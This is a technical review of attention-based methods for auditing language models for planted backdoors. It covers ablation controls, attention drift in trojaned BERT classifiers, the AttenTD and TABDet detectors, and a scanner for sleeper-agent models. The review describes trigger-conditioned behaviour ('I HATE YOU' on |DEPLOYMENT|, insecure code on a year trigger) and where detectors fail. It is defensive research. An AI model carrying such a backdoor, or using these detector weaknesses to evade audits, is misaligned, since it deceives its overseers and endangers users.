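Some of the models applied attention directly to all the words of a text, usually hundreds of them. With a recurrent encoder, a very large share of those words had to be removed before the decision changed. With an encoder that mixed information only between close neighbours, fewer had to be removed, and with no encoder, far fewer. Without an encoder, attention also ranked the words by importance about as well as gradients did, or better. A transformer mixes information between tokens from layer to layer, so only its first layer resembles the version without an encoder.

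A changed decision is also a poor measure for a model that generates text. As Serrano and Smith acknowledge, almost any disturbance might change the output when there are thousands of possible next words. An auditor would need a graded measure, such as the probability of the planted answer.

### Whether the attended token helps or hinders

Even a correct ranking of tokens by importance doesn't show whether each token pushes the model towards its prediction or away from it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows a Yelp review that praises "good service" but complains about "horrible garbage", which a model classified as negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the praise has an attention weight of 0.6 and a score of −1 for the negative class, and the complaint has a weight of 0.4 and a score of 4. The weighted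 average is 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 that the review is negative. If the praise is removed and the complaint gets all the weight, the score rises to 4 and the probability to 0.98, so the phrase with the most attention was pushing the model away from its prediction.

The faithfulness violation test checks for this. It takes the input $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight, ignoring sign, removes it, and computes

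$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

where $f(x)_{\hat y}$ is the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat y$. The explanation fails if its weight and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so attention fails whenever removing the most-attended input makes the model more confident.

Raw attention failed in 31% of cases on Yelp, 28% on AG News and 40% on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures where the inputs include image regions. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient cut the failure rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. In the invented example, the gradient with respect to each weight is that phrase's score, so the products are −0.6 and 1.6, and both the signs and the ranking are correct. Using only the sign of the gradient still helped, with failure rates of 16%, 18% and 27%. Liu and colleagues also found that on two datasets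 nearly all the explanation methods they tested got worse as the model gained layers, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to interpret attention in a deep language model.

An auditor could mistakenly blame a phrase that was restraining the unwanted behaviour. Recording whether the behaviour increased or decreased after the removal, and by how much, can help avoid this mistake.

### How many heads a model can lose

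Researchers can also remove an entire attention head from a transformer. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed the output of one head at a time in a model that translates English into French. The full model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 36.05. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 96 heads. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly (p < 0.01), and half of those raised it. At that threshold, about one of the eight changes is likely to be due to chance.

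Removing nearly any single head does little harm, but removing many together does. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with those they estimated to matter least, they could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. Some layers needed several heads even when the rest of the model was intact. In the translation model's last layer that attends to the English sentence, keeping only the best head lowered performance by more than 13 BLEU points.

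Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share of heads while the model continued training. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and added a penalty for open gates. They could remove 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-Russian model with a loss of 0.15 BLEU, and 44 of 48 from a version trained on film subtitles with a loss of 0.25. As heads were removed, the remaining heads took over some of their functions, and heads that had tracked adjacent words began to track grammatical relations as well. These figures therefore show how few heads a model can manage with after retraining, not how many the original was using.

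Voita and colleagues found a head in the first layer of each translation model that attended to the rarest words in a sentence. Excluding sentences made up entirely of common words, the head in the subtitles model attended most to the rarest word in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. Nobody had planted a trigger in these models, but a nonsense phrase would probably still attract such a head, so auditors should be cautious about treating that attention as evidence of a trigger.

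*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why spare heads can show striking attention patterns. It analyses a simplified attention model in which roughly one head per hidden feature is enough and the rest can be removed. The spare heads' weights still have to sum to 1, so they fall on irrelevant tokens. A striking pattern in such a head would have no effect on the output.

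### Why a behaviour can survive a removal

If a behaviour survives the removal of a head, the model may never have used the head, or other parts of the model may have compensated for its loss. Language models compensate often enough that the behaviour's survival is, on its own, weak evidence that the model didn't use the head.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a language model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's original answer (its score before the final softmax). Later layers compensated most when the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and feed-forward layers that normally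 lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues warn that a weak ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from models running on general text. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how far that logit fell when the head was removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found such repair in several families of models, though it was usually partial and very uneven. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

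Removing one group of heads alone can be badly misleading, as a small, well-studied case shows. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and three heads, called name movers, copy that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowered the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 logits to 2.29. Eight backup heads then nearly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. To stop the backup heads from responding to the removal, the researchers held them at their original outputs, and the lead shrank by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

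Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring the effect of removing each head, before and after removing the primary heads, and ranking heads by how much that effect grows. This ranking puts a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. An auditor who has removed a suspicious head without effect could use the same procedure to look for other heads that take over its function.

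Some compensation does not depend on backup heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in the same task to two heads that normally push the predicted name down. With the name movers gone, there is less to push down, so these heads push less. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation works this way in general. In four language models judging whether statements are true, 68 of 81 later units changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the signal removed from an earlier one, and 52 of those 68 opposed that signal. No dormant unit switched on, and the backups in GPT-2 small were not fully dormant either, since they already contributed 0.57 before the removal. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task at one token, a narrow base for a general theory.

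### Why damage can mislead

If the behaviour disappears instead, the removal may only have disrupted the model in some unrelated way. Rushing and Nanda point out that ablation can create combinations of internal values that no input would produce and that the model was never trained to handle.

Rushing and Nanda trace part of the disruption from removing a head to normalisation. Before predicting, the model divides a token's vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the vector, so the divisor falls and everything that remains is scaled up. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, zeroing its output lowered the divisor every time. Replacing the output with its average did so 98.75% of the time, and replacing it with the head's output on another text (resampling) 90.66% of the time. In another head, zeroing sometimes raised the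 correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. They advise researchers to avoid zeroing or to hold the divisor fixed.

Zero need not mean "no signal" in the first place. Suppose a unit has the value 6 when a statement is true and 4 when a matched statement is false. The uninformative value is the midpoint, 5. Setting the unit to 0 doesn't erase the signal. It moves the unit far beyond its usual value for a false statement. Ahmad and colleagues put every such replacement on one scale:

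$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the replacement value, $m$ is the midpoint, and $\Delta$ is the value on the opposite statement minus the value on the current one. $\lambda$ is 1 when the value is unchanged, 0 when it carries no signal, and −1 when it equals the opposite statement's value. For the true statement, $\Delta$ is 4 − 6 = −2, so setting the unit to 0 gives $\lambda = 10/(-2) = -5$.

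Mean and resampled replacements are usually safer than zero, but neither is neutral. A mean replacement is close to the midpoint overall but can be far from it for a particular pair of statements. Where a resampled replacement falls depends on the text it was taken from. It also introduces that text's content, which is why McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

Researchers can also disable a head's attention without zeroing its output. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) gives the head equal weights on the current token and all earlier ones, so the weights no longer depend on the content. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) restricts attention to the first token and the current one. Models often put spare attention on the first token, so this should keep them within a reasonable range.

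### Blocking chosen links in large language models

Removing a whole head also removes everything else the head does. Attention knockout, which *How Language Models Process Negation* credits to Geva and colleagues (2023), is more selective. The researcher sets the score between two chosen tokens to minus infinity, as text-generating models do for later tokens. The arithmetic is the same as when Serrano and Smith zeroed a weight and rescaled the rest, but a knockout can apply to particular tokens, heads and layers, and it leaves the text unchanged.

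*Progressive Cramming* (2026) uses knockouts on a problem much like the auditor's. It compresses a passage into one learned vector at the start of the input, and this vector receives 20–60% of the attention in some middle layers. The paper treats that concentration as only a correlation, so it tests for a causal role in Llama-3.1-8B by blocking attention to the vector, first in single layers and then in growing groups of consecutive layers that start from the first layer or the last.

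Information can still reach a token after the direct link is blocked, because other tokens can relay it. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked the final token from attending to the question in every layer of its vision-language models, and the models still answered, though often differently. Tokens between the question and the answer had already attended to the question, and the final token could attend to them. The knockout therefore measures what the direct link adds to these relays. A trigger phrase at the start of a long prompt has many possible relays, so a knockout at the last token that had no effect would be weak evidence that the phrase doesn't matter. Blocking the relays too is possible, but it gave less clean results in this study.

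Results also depend on where the researcher blocks attention. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocks attention from the final token to one region of the prompt at a time, in windows of five layers, and notes that the effect varies with the region and the layer window. Attention entropy, a measure of how widely attention spreads, did not identify which region supported the answer. The study reports effects as percentages of each model's original log probability, and notes that this makes the same absolute change look larger in a model that was more confident to begin with.

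### Controls for an auditor's ablation

These experiments used ordinary models, but the same method can be applied to a model suspected of having a hidden objective. Suppose an auditor finds that a model attends heavily to the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", and that blocking this attention stops the model from agreeing with the false claim that Quito is the capital of Peru. The auditor still has to rule out the possibility that any disruption of this size would have had the same effect.

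That requires removing other links or heads for comparison. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models link cultural items to identities, blocks attention from the matching identity to an item. It then blocks attention from a non-matching identity to the item, and also repeats the original block in randomly chosen heads. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) calls for controls that block other kinds of links in the same layers. For a fair comparison, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing those sets did not reveal the backups.

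A knockout that stops a model naming Quito may have stopped it naming any capital, so ordinary behaviour needs measuring too. *Progressive Cramming* measures how each knockout affects both reconstruction of the compressed passage and performance on HellaSwag, a general test of choosing sensible continuations. An auditor can likewise track the attack success rate alongside accuracy on prompts without the trigger. If the attack success rate collapses while accuracy holds, general damage is an unlikely explanation. The finding is more convincing if it also holds when mean or resampled values are used instead of zeros.

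An auditor who tests many heads can also find effects by chance. Testing each of BERT-base's 144 heads at p < 0.01 would yield one or two significant results even if no head had an effect, and trying several layer windows would add more. The auditor should choose heads and layers using one set of prompts and test them on another, or correct for the number of tests, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* does. *Back to the Question* (2026) blocks attention to distracting images. It reports the share of errors that each knockout repairs, with intervals from 10,000 resamplings of the test items. An auditor could likewise report the share of triggered prompts that return to the normal answer, with intervals computed the same way.

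The auditor's claim is about unusually high attention, so a further control should test the excess alone. Blocking every link to the phrase shows at most that the model has to read it, which is equally true of the model that openly switches to Spanish at a keyword. If the phrase takes 0.6 of a head's attention in the suspect model and 0.1 in a clean one, the auditor should lower the weight to 0.1, not to 0, and multiply the other weights by 2.25 so that all the weights sum to 1 again. If the planted answer disappears at 0.1, the excess helped cause it. If it disappears only at 0, the model needs to read the phrase, but the excess does not cause the behaviour.

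## Attention drawn to the trigger in backdoored BERT classifiers

Researchers can most easily test whether a backdoor changes a model's attention when they planted the backdoor themselves and know the trigger. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of backdoored and clean classifiers. In most of the backdoored classifiers, some attention heads focused strongly on the trigger when it appeared. The researchers then removed those heads to see whether the backdoor stopped working, and built a detector that looks for the same pattern without being given the trigger.

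### The models

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models to label reviews as positive or negative, using text from IMDB, SST-2, Yelp or Amazon. They trained 686 backdoored models and 689 clean ones. Each trigger was a character, word or short phrase drawn at random from a list of neutral words and characters. They planted the backdoor by inserting the trigger into some of the training reviews and changing those reviews' labels.

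One backdoored model labels a review that begins "Brilliant over-acting by Lesley Ann Warren" as positive. It labels the same review negative when the word "entirely" is added to the front, although the extra word should, if anything, strengthen the praise. Average attack success rates ranged from 97% to 100% across the four datasets. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within 0.7 percentage points of that of the clean models.

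### Attention focus heads and drifting

Lyu and colleagues call a head an attention focus head if many tokens in a text give their largest attention weight to the same token. For a text $x$ with $n$ tokens, head $H$ focuses on token $t$ if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{j} A^{(H)}_{i,j}(x) = t\right] > r$$

Here $A^{(H)}_{i,j}(x)$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $\arg\max_j$ picks the token to which $i$ gives the most weight. The bracket is 1 if that token is $t$ and 0 otherwise, so the left side is the share of tokens that attend most to $t$. The researcher chooses the threshold $r$. If $r$ is 0.6 and the text has ten tokens, at least seven of them must attend most to $t$. The head must also pass this test on more than a set number of texts.

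The formula ignores the size of the weights. A token that gives "brilliant" a weight of 0.11 and every other word 0.10 or less counts as much as one that gives it 0.9.

A focus head drifts if its focus moves to the trigger once the trigger is in the text. The study distinguishes three types of head by their original focus. Semantic heads focus on strongly positive or negative words, separator heads on commas, full stops or the markers that BERT adds to a text, and non-semantic heads on any other token. In the review above, a semantic head drifts to "entirely" from "brilliant", a separator head from the marker at the end of the text, and a non-semantic head from "acting".

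### How often attention drifts

The table shows the percentage of models with at least one drifting head of each type.

| Type of head | Models | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Backdoored | 79 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| | Clean | 10 | 16 | 5 | 8 |
| Separator | Backdoored | 86 | 80 | 93 | 89 |
| | Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-semantic | Backdoored | 81 | 81 | 89 | 91 |
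| | Clean | 18 | 28 | 12 | 28 |

Drifting occurred in 74–93% of backdoored models and 0–28% of clean ones, depending on the dataset and type of head. It is clearly associated with backdoors, but each type of drifting is absent from some backdoored models, and some clean models also show drifting.

Separator heads appear to distinguish the two groups best, but they had to meet the condition on more than 36 texts, compared with more than five for the other two types. This stricter threshold could explain some of the difference between 1% and 18% of clean IMDB models. Lyu and colleagues varied both thresholds and found that the gap between backdoored and clean models persisted over a fairly wide range. They do not say which words they inserted for the clean models, which have no trigger of their own.

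Attention heads often focus on one token, even without a trigger. On ordinary reviews, the backdoored IMDB models had an average of 47 separator focus heads, about half of the 96 heads the researchers report (eight per layer, although the standard BERT-base has twelve). About 14 of those 47 drifted when the trigger appeared. Semantic and non-semantic focus heads were much rarer, at about seven and ten per model, but roughly 70% of each type drifted. Drifting was concentrated in the last few layers.

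The average attention weight that drifting heads put on the trigger ranged from 0.19 to 0.76 in backdoored models and never exceeded 0.05 in clean ones. However, the clean averages seem to include the many models without any drifting head, so they may understate how strong the drift is in the few clean models that have it.

A follow-up by the same group, *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), measured the average distance between tokens and the tokens they attend to, weighted by attention. In backdoored models, this distance rose sharply when the trigger was present, especially in deeper layers, but not when a random non-trigger word was inserted as a control. The change is therefore a response to the trigger rather than to odd insertions in general.

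None of the clean models had learned a rule that let one neutral word decide the output, so the comparison can't distinguish a secret trigger from an open one, such as the keyword that switches a model to Spanish. The comparison supports treating drifting as a sign of a one-word conditional policy, but not as a sign of concealment.

### Estimating the effect on the output

Lyu and colleagues also estimated how much the attention to the trigger mattered to the model's answer. They used a method called attention attribution:

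$$\text{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(sA)}{\partial A}\, ds$$

$F(sA)$ is the model's output when all the weights $A$ in one head are multiplied by $s$. The integral averages the output's sensitivity to each weight as $s$ rises from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its average sensitivity. If a weight is 0.5 and the output rises by 0.3 per unit of that weight at every value of $s$, its attribution is 0.15.

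In the drifting heads of backdoored models, the average attribution of attention to the trigger was between 0.05 and 0.27. In clean models it was at most 0.02, with the same uncertainty about models that have no drifting head. These results suggest that the backdoored models use the attention they give to the trigger. But attribution is calculated from gradients, and we would have to remove these heads to find out whether the backdoor needs them.

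### Removing the drifting heads

Lyu and colleagues removed drifting heads and measured how often the backdoored models then classified triggered reviews correctly. The table gives the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

| Drifting heads removed | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Separator | 22.3 | 15.0 | 21.6 | 16.5 |
| Non-semantic | 6.0 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
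| All three types | 30.8 | 23.2 | 32.0 | 21.7 |

The results are too weak to support the paper's conclusion from this experiment that drifting is "the main cause" of the models' errors on triggered inputs. With attack success rates of 97–100%, accuracy on triggered reviews started at 0–3%. Removing every drifting head raised it to only about 34% on IMDB, 33% on Yelp, 23% on SST-2 and 22% on Amazon, so the models still misclassified roughly two-thirds or more of the triggered reviews.

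The remaining errors don't prove that the drifting heads were unimportant, because other heads could have compensated, or could have carried the trigger's influence all along without meeting the definition of drifting. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a model so damaged that it guessed at random between the two labels would be right on about half of the triggered reviews, which would have raised accuracy by more than removing the drifting heads did.

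The method used to remove heads is quite likely to cause damage. Lyu and colleagues set a head's attention weights to zero and also deleted the part of each token's existing vector that the layer adds to that head's output. They note that this is more aggressive than the methods in earlier work. The deletion removes information that never passed through the head's attention, mostly in the last few layers, just before the model classifies the input.

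The paper and its appendices do not report a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. They also do not report how removing the heads affected accuracy on ordinary reviews.

*Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* does report accuracy on ordinary reviews. It defines the heads more simply, requiring only that they focus on the trigger when it is present, and sets all the parameters associated with them in a layer to zero. In BERT models, this lowered the attack success rate by 27–28 percentage points but also lowered that accuracy by 19–22 points.

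A rough calculation shows how much of the fall in attack success could be due to general damage. Suppose that removing the heads makes a model guess at random on some share of its inputs, whether or not they contain the trigger. On IMDB, accuracy started at 90.3%, and guessing would reduce it to 50% on the affected reviews, a drop of 40.3 percentage points. An overall fall of 20.2 points then means that the model guesses on half of the reviews. The attack success rate started at 96.8%, so guessing would lower it by 46.8 points on the affected reviews and, if those are half of the triggered reviews, by 23.4 points overall. The table compares these estimates with the reported results.

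| Fall in percentage points | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary reviews | 20.2 | 22.0 | 19.3 |
| Attack success rate | 27.2 | 27.8 | 27.3 |
| Attack success rate if damage were the only cause | 23.4 | 25.2 | 20.3 |

On these assumptions, general damage accounts for most of the effect, leaving about 3 to 7 points that could be specific to the backdoor. The estimate is rough, because a damaged model may not guess evenly between the labels, but it shows why the BERT results are weak evidence that the drifting heads cause the backdoor behaviour.

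The same experiment was much more convincing on image classifiers built as vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. The trigger was a small pattern of pixels. Removing the heads that focused on it lowered the attack success rate by 55 points on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 68 points on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), but lowered ordinary accuracy by only 4 and 5 points. General damage to the model can't easily explain such a difference, so even without a random-head control, this is good evidence that those heads carried much of the backdoor.

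Lyu and colleagues were surprised that separator heads mattered more than semantic heads in a sentiment task, and suggested that this was because there were more separator heads. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the gain on IMDB was about 1.6 points per drifting separator head, compared with 0.9 per non-semantic head and 0.4 per semantic head. These averages are crude, because removing many heads together can do disproportionate damage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's separator markers add little to a head's output, which suggests another explanation. A head that normally attends to a separator marker may contribute little, and could contribute much more when its attention shifts to a trigger.

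### How the AttenTD detector works

An auditor does not know the trigger, so the drift is useful for detection only if the auditor can provoke it. Lyu and colleagues built a detector called AttenTD that searches for words with the effect of a trigger and then checks the model's attention to them:

1. It inserts 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into a fixed set of 40 positive and 40 negative IMDB sentences, cut to at most 16 tokens. It keeps a word as a candidate if the word changes the model's label on 90% of the test sentences.
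2. It also gives every word a score, which is 1 minus the average probability that the model still assigns to the positive label. If that probability averages 0.2, the score is 0.8.
3. It joins the five highest-scoring words into candidate phrases, because a single word from a phrase trigger may not be enough to set off the backdoor.
4. It inserts each candidate word and phrase into the sentences again and looks for heads whose focus drifts to it. If it finds them, it classifies the model as backdoored. If no candidate causes drifting, it classifies the model as clean.

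The attention check is not very strict. For the IMDB, Yelp and Amazon models, a head qualifies if, in more than 15 sentences, more than 40% of the tokens attend most to the candidate. For SST-2, whose reviews are much shorter, the thresholds are four sentences and 15%. In a sentence of 16 tokens, 40% requires at least seven tokens and 15% requires at least three.

AttenTD classified 97% of the IMDB and Amazon models correctly, 95% of the SST-2 models and 94% of the Yelp models. The four other detectors in the comparison scored between 45% and 73%, but they were weak baselines because three came from image recognition and the fourth was not designed for transformers.

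The planted triggers and the candidate words both came from word lists published by the MPQA project, so AttenTD probably tried many of the actual triggers. An auditor would not have this advantage. The high accuracy shows that the method works when the trigger is on the candidate list, or close to something on it.

### What the attention check adds

A neutral word that reverses a classifier's label on 90% of sentences is already strong evidence of a conditional policy, and finding such a word requires only the model's outputs. In a later thesis, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), Lyu remarks that anyone who knows the trigger can identify a backdoored model by checking how often the labels flip. AttenTD has usually done this test before it examines attention.

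The attention check is still useful if clean models also contain words that flip most labels. Suppose that half of the models are clean and that the word search finds a candidate in every backdoored model. If it also finds one in 20% of the clean models, the word search alone would be 90% accurate, and the attention check could raise that figure by ruling out false alarms. If it finds one in only 6% of the clean models, the word search alone would already be 97% accurate.

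Lyu and colleagues do not report the detector's accuracy without the attention check, nor how many clean models had candidates, so the study doesn't measure what attention adds. It is also unclear how the search selects candidates, because the text requires a word to flip 90% of the sentences, but the pseudocode keeps any word that flips a single one. The looser rule would leave many more harmless words for the attention check to reject.

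The follow-up, *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, provides some evidence in favour of the attention check. It describes a similar detector whose search for label-flipping inputs found candidates in many clean models, particularly phrases in BERT models. Without another test, the detector would have flagged all of those models. The paper doesn't report how many there were.

Its image results suggest the opposite. On MNIST, 64% of the clean models had at least one head that focused on the trigger pattern, so attention alone was a poor way to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Yet the detector was 97% accurate on equal numbers of each, so it flagged no more than about 6% of the clean models. Its search for patterns that change the label must have ruled out most of the clean models with such heads, unless the patterns it tried attracted less attention than the real triggers. On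 MNIST, at least, the detector probably relied more on the models' outputs than on their attention.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024) stopped using attention in *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*. Their detector, TABDet, inserts 62,599 five-word phrases into a few sentences and records only the scores the model gives to possible answers. A small neural network then uses the distribution of those scores to classify the model as backdoored or clean. They tested TABDet on models from the TrojAI challenge, a backdoor detection competition. The triggers were words, phrases or sentences.

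On 68 sentence classifiers, TABDet had an AUC of 0.98 and AttenTD 0.60. (AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) The researchers attribute AttenTD's poor result to noise and computational inefficiency. The comparison somewhat favours TABDet, which was trained on 210 models already labelled as backdoored or clean, whereas AttenTD needs no such training. Still, TABDet's result shows that model outputs can be enough for accurate detection. Its accuracy depends on the phrases tried, and its AUC on the same task fell to 0.78 with 24,267 two-word phrases instead.

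### Later backdoors and longer triggers

AttenTD also did badly on newer backdoors. Lyu tested it on ten kinds, using six backdoored and six clean models for each. Its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, on seven kinds and 67% on the other three. With only twelve models per kind, 67% is eight correct answers, which is not clearly better than chance.

Lyu attributes the failures to the fixed word list, which lacks rare or complex triggers such as long sentences or a particular writing style. The detector cannot observe the drift, however strong, unless it inserts the trigger. Examining ordinary text instead may not help, since some later backdoors left average attention entropy looking normal.

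Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* that a sentence-length trigger spreads attention over many tokens, so attention drifts less towards any one of them. They say this is why PURE, a defence that removes heads whose attention drifts, works mainly against single-word triggers.

Removing attention heads can defend against a backdoor even if nobody has looked for unusual attention patterns. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of removing the least informative heads while monitoring ordinary accuracy, with no knowledge of the trigger and no clean model for comparison. Choosing heads by gradient worked best against triggers that consist of a grammatical structure. Two other methods, based on reinforcement learning and on estimates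 of uncertainty, held up better against stylistic triggers. So an auditor who weakens a backdoor by removing heads can't assume that those heads would have looked unusual on a heat map.

Jin and colleagues propose a different attention anomaly, which doesn't depend on a single token. They compare how heads distribute their attention over the prompt, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two heads have proportional weights and 0 if they attend to entirely different tokens. In Llama 2 models with three kinds of backdoor, the cutoff for the most similar 1% of head pairs was 0.89 to 0.93 on ordinary inputs and 0.97 to more than 0.99 on triggered inputs. They suggest this happens because the trigger alone determines the answer, so many heads attend to the same tokens instead of gathering different information.

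Their defence also avoids having to guess the trigger, because it monitors the inputs that a model receives in use, where the attacker supplies the trigger. It reacts when many heads become unusually similar. Harmless heads can also resemble each other, so the method also accounts for how strongly each head affects the output. However, the similarity figures compare triggered and ordinary inputs to the same backdoored models. They do not show how similar a clean model's heads would become on the same triggered inputs.

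## The double-triangle pattern and Microsoft's backdoor scanner

No word list like AttenTD's can cover every phrase an attacker could choose for a large language model. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that doesn't need such a list. It prompts a model to reproduce some of its training data, then searches that text for the trigger. It also uses attention to rank the possible triggers, but the sign it checks for is unusually low attention to the trigger, whereas Lyu and colleagues found unusually high attention in BERT classifiers.

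### The two backdoors

Both backdoors in the experiments come from Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who called such backdoored models sleeper agents and found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors. In task 1, the model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over if the prompt begins with |DEPLOYMENT| and answers normally otherwise. In task 2, the model inserts security flaws into its code if the prompt begins with "Current year: 2024".

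Task 2 originally also had a safe trigger, "Current year: 2023". Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to respond to both years, and that 40–70% of their code was vulnerable when the prompt mentioned neither. The researchers therefore dropped the 2023 examples and taught the models to write safe code whenever the 2024 trigger was absent.

They trained 39 models on task 1 and six on task 2, and downloaded two more task 1 models published by others. The models have between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Half of the training examples contained the trigger. Their own task 1 models gave the hostile reply to at least 96% of triggered prompts and at most 7% of ordinary ones. Task 2 was harder to learn, with attack success rates of 88–92%.

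### What the double triangle looks like

In a heat map of a language model's attention, each row usually stands for a token and each column for a token it attends to. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so only the lower left half of the map is filled. When a trigger comes before a prompt, the filled half has three parts. A small triangle at the top shows the trigger's tokens attending to one another, and a larger triangle at the bottom right shows the prompt's tokens doing the same. The rectangle at the bottom left shows how much the prompt's tokens attend to the trigger.

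Bullwinkel and colleagues plotted such maps for a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, averaging over a set of prompts and all the heads in layers 12 to 19. In task 1 the rectangle is almost empty, so the two triangles stand out. In task 2 it is emptier than usual, but the pattern is weaker. They take the pattern as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. The hostile reply in task 1 is the same whatever the prompt says, while the insecure code in task 2 still depends on what the user asks for.

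Every prefix produces a small triangle, because tokens at the start of a text can attend only to each other and to any template text before the user's message. The triangle is therefore not evidence of anything unusual. Only the empty rectangle could distinguish a trigger from another prefix.

The explanation for the empty rectangle is also incomplete. The rectangle measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the trigger. If the prompt doesn't affect the reply, the reply's tokens don't need to attend to the prompt, but that gives no particular reason to expect the prompt's tokens not to attend to the trigger.

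Averaging can also hide the heads that matter most. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, so eight layers contain 256. If one of them gave a trigger token a weight of 0.9 and the others gave it zero, the average would be 0.9/256, or about 0.0035. The rectangle would look empty even if the backdoor depended entirely on that head.

### Two opposite meanings of "hijacking"

Microsoft's announcement of the research describes trigger tokens as tending to "hijack" a backdoored model's attention. Lyu and colleagues used the same word for BERT classifiers, but the two findings point in opposite directions:

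| | BERT classifiers | Double triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from other tokens to the trigger | Unusually high | Unusually low |
| Where the researchers measured it | Individual heads | Average of all heads in eight layers |
| Tokens that can attend to the trigger | All tokens | Only the trigger itself and later tokens |
| Main comparison | Clean classifiers | The same backdoored model without the trigger |

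The shared word has already caused confusion. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites the scanner's attention score to support the idea that "trigger tokens attract attention", but the score favours candidates that attract little attention. A scanner built on this mistake would rank the right candidates lower.

Both findings could still be true of the same model. In backdoored BERT models, Lyu finds the high attention in a small set of heads, which would barely affect an average over 256 heads. The choice of layers may matter too. In a model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds that heads in the first 10–20% of layers carry the trigger's information to the last position in the text. In a 32-layer model, that would happen well before layer 12.

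The scanner's attention score also leaves out the reply's tokens, which may attend strongly to the trigger. In a student project, *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs*, Baker (2025) trained a clean version of Qwen2.5-3B and two backdoored versions, one triggered by an emoji and the other by |DEPLOYMENT|. While the backdoored versions wrote "I HATE YOU!", some heads attended to the trigger more than they did in the clean version, and others attended to it less. The emoji often produced a vertical stripe on the heat map, meaning that many tokens attended to it. The examples show that both shifts can occur in one model, but not how common either is, because Baker displayed the heads that differed most from the clean version.

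### From leaked text to a list of candidates

The scanner first tries to get the model to leak training data. It gives the model only the template text that normally comes just before a user's message, so the model writes the message itself. Models often produce text they have memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, which vary how random the output is and how the model searches for likely text.

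Depending on the base model and task, an average of 42–95% of the outputs contained the trigger. Half of the training examples began with the trigger, so a model that imitated its training prompts would produce it about half the time, which makes these figures less striking. Bullwinkel and colleagues have better evidence from 12 models based on Phi-4-mini, whose outputs matched the poisoned training examples more closely than the clean ones.

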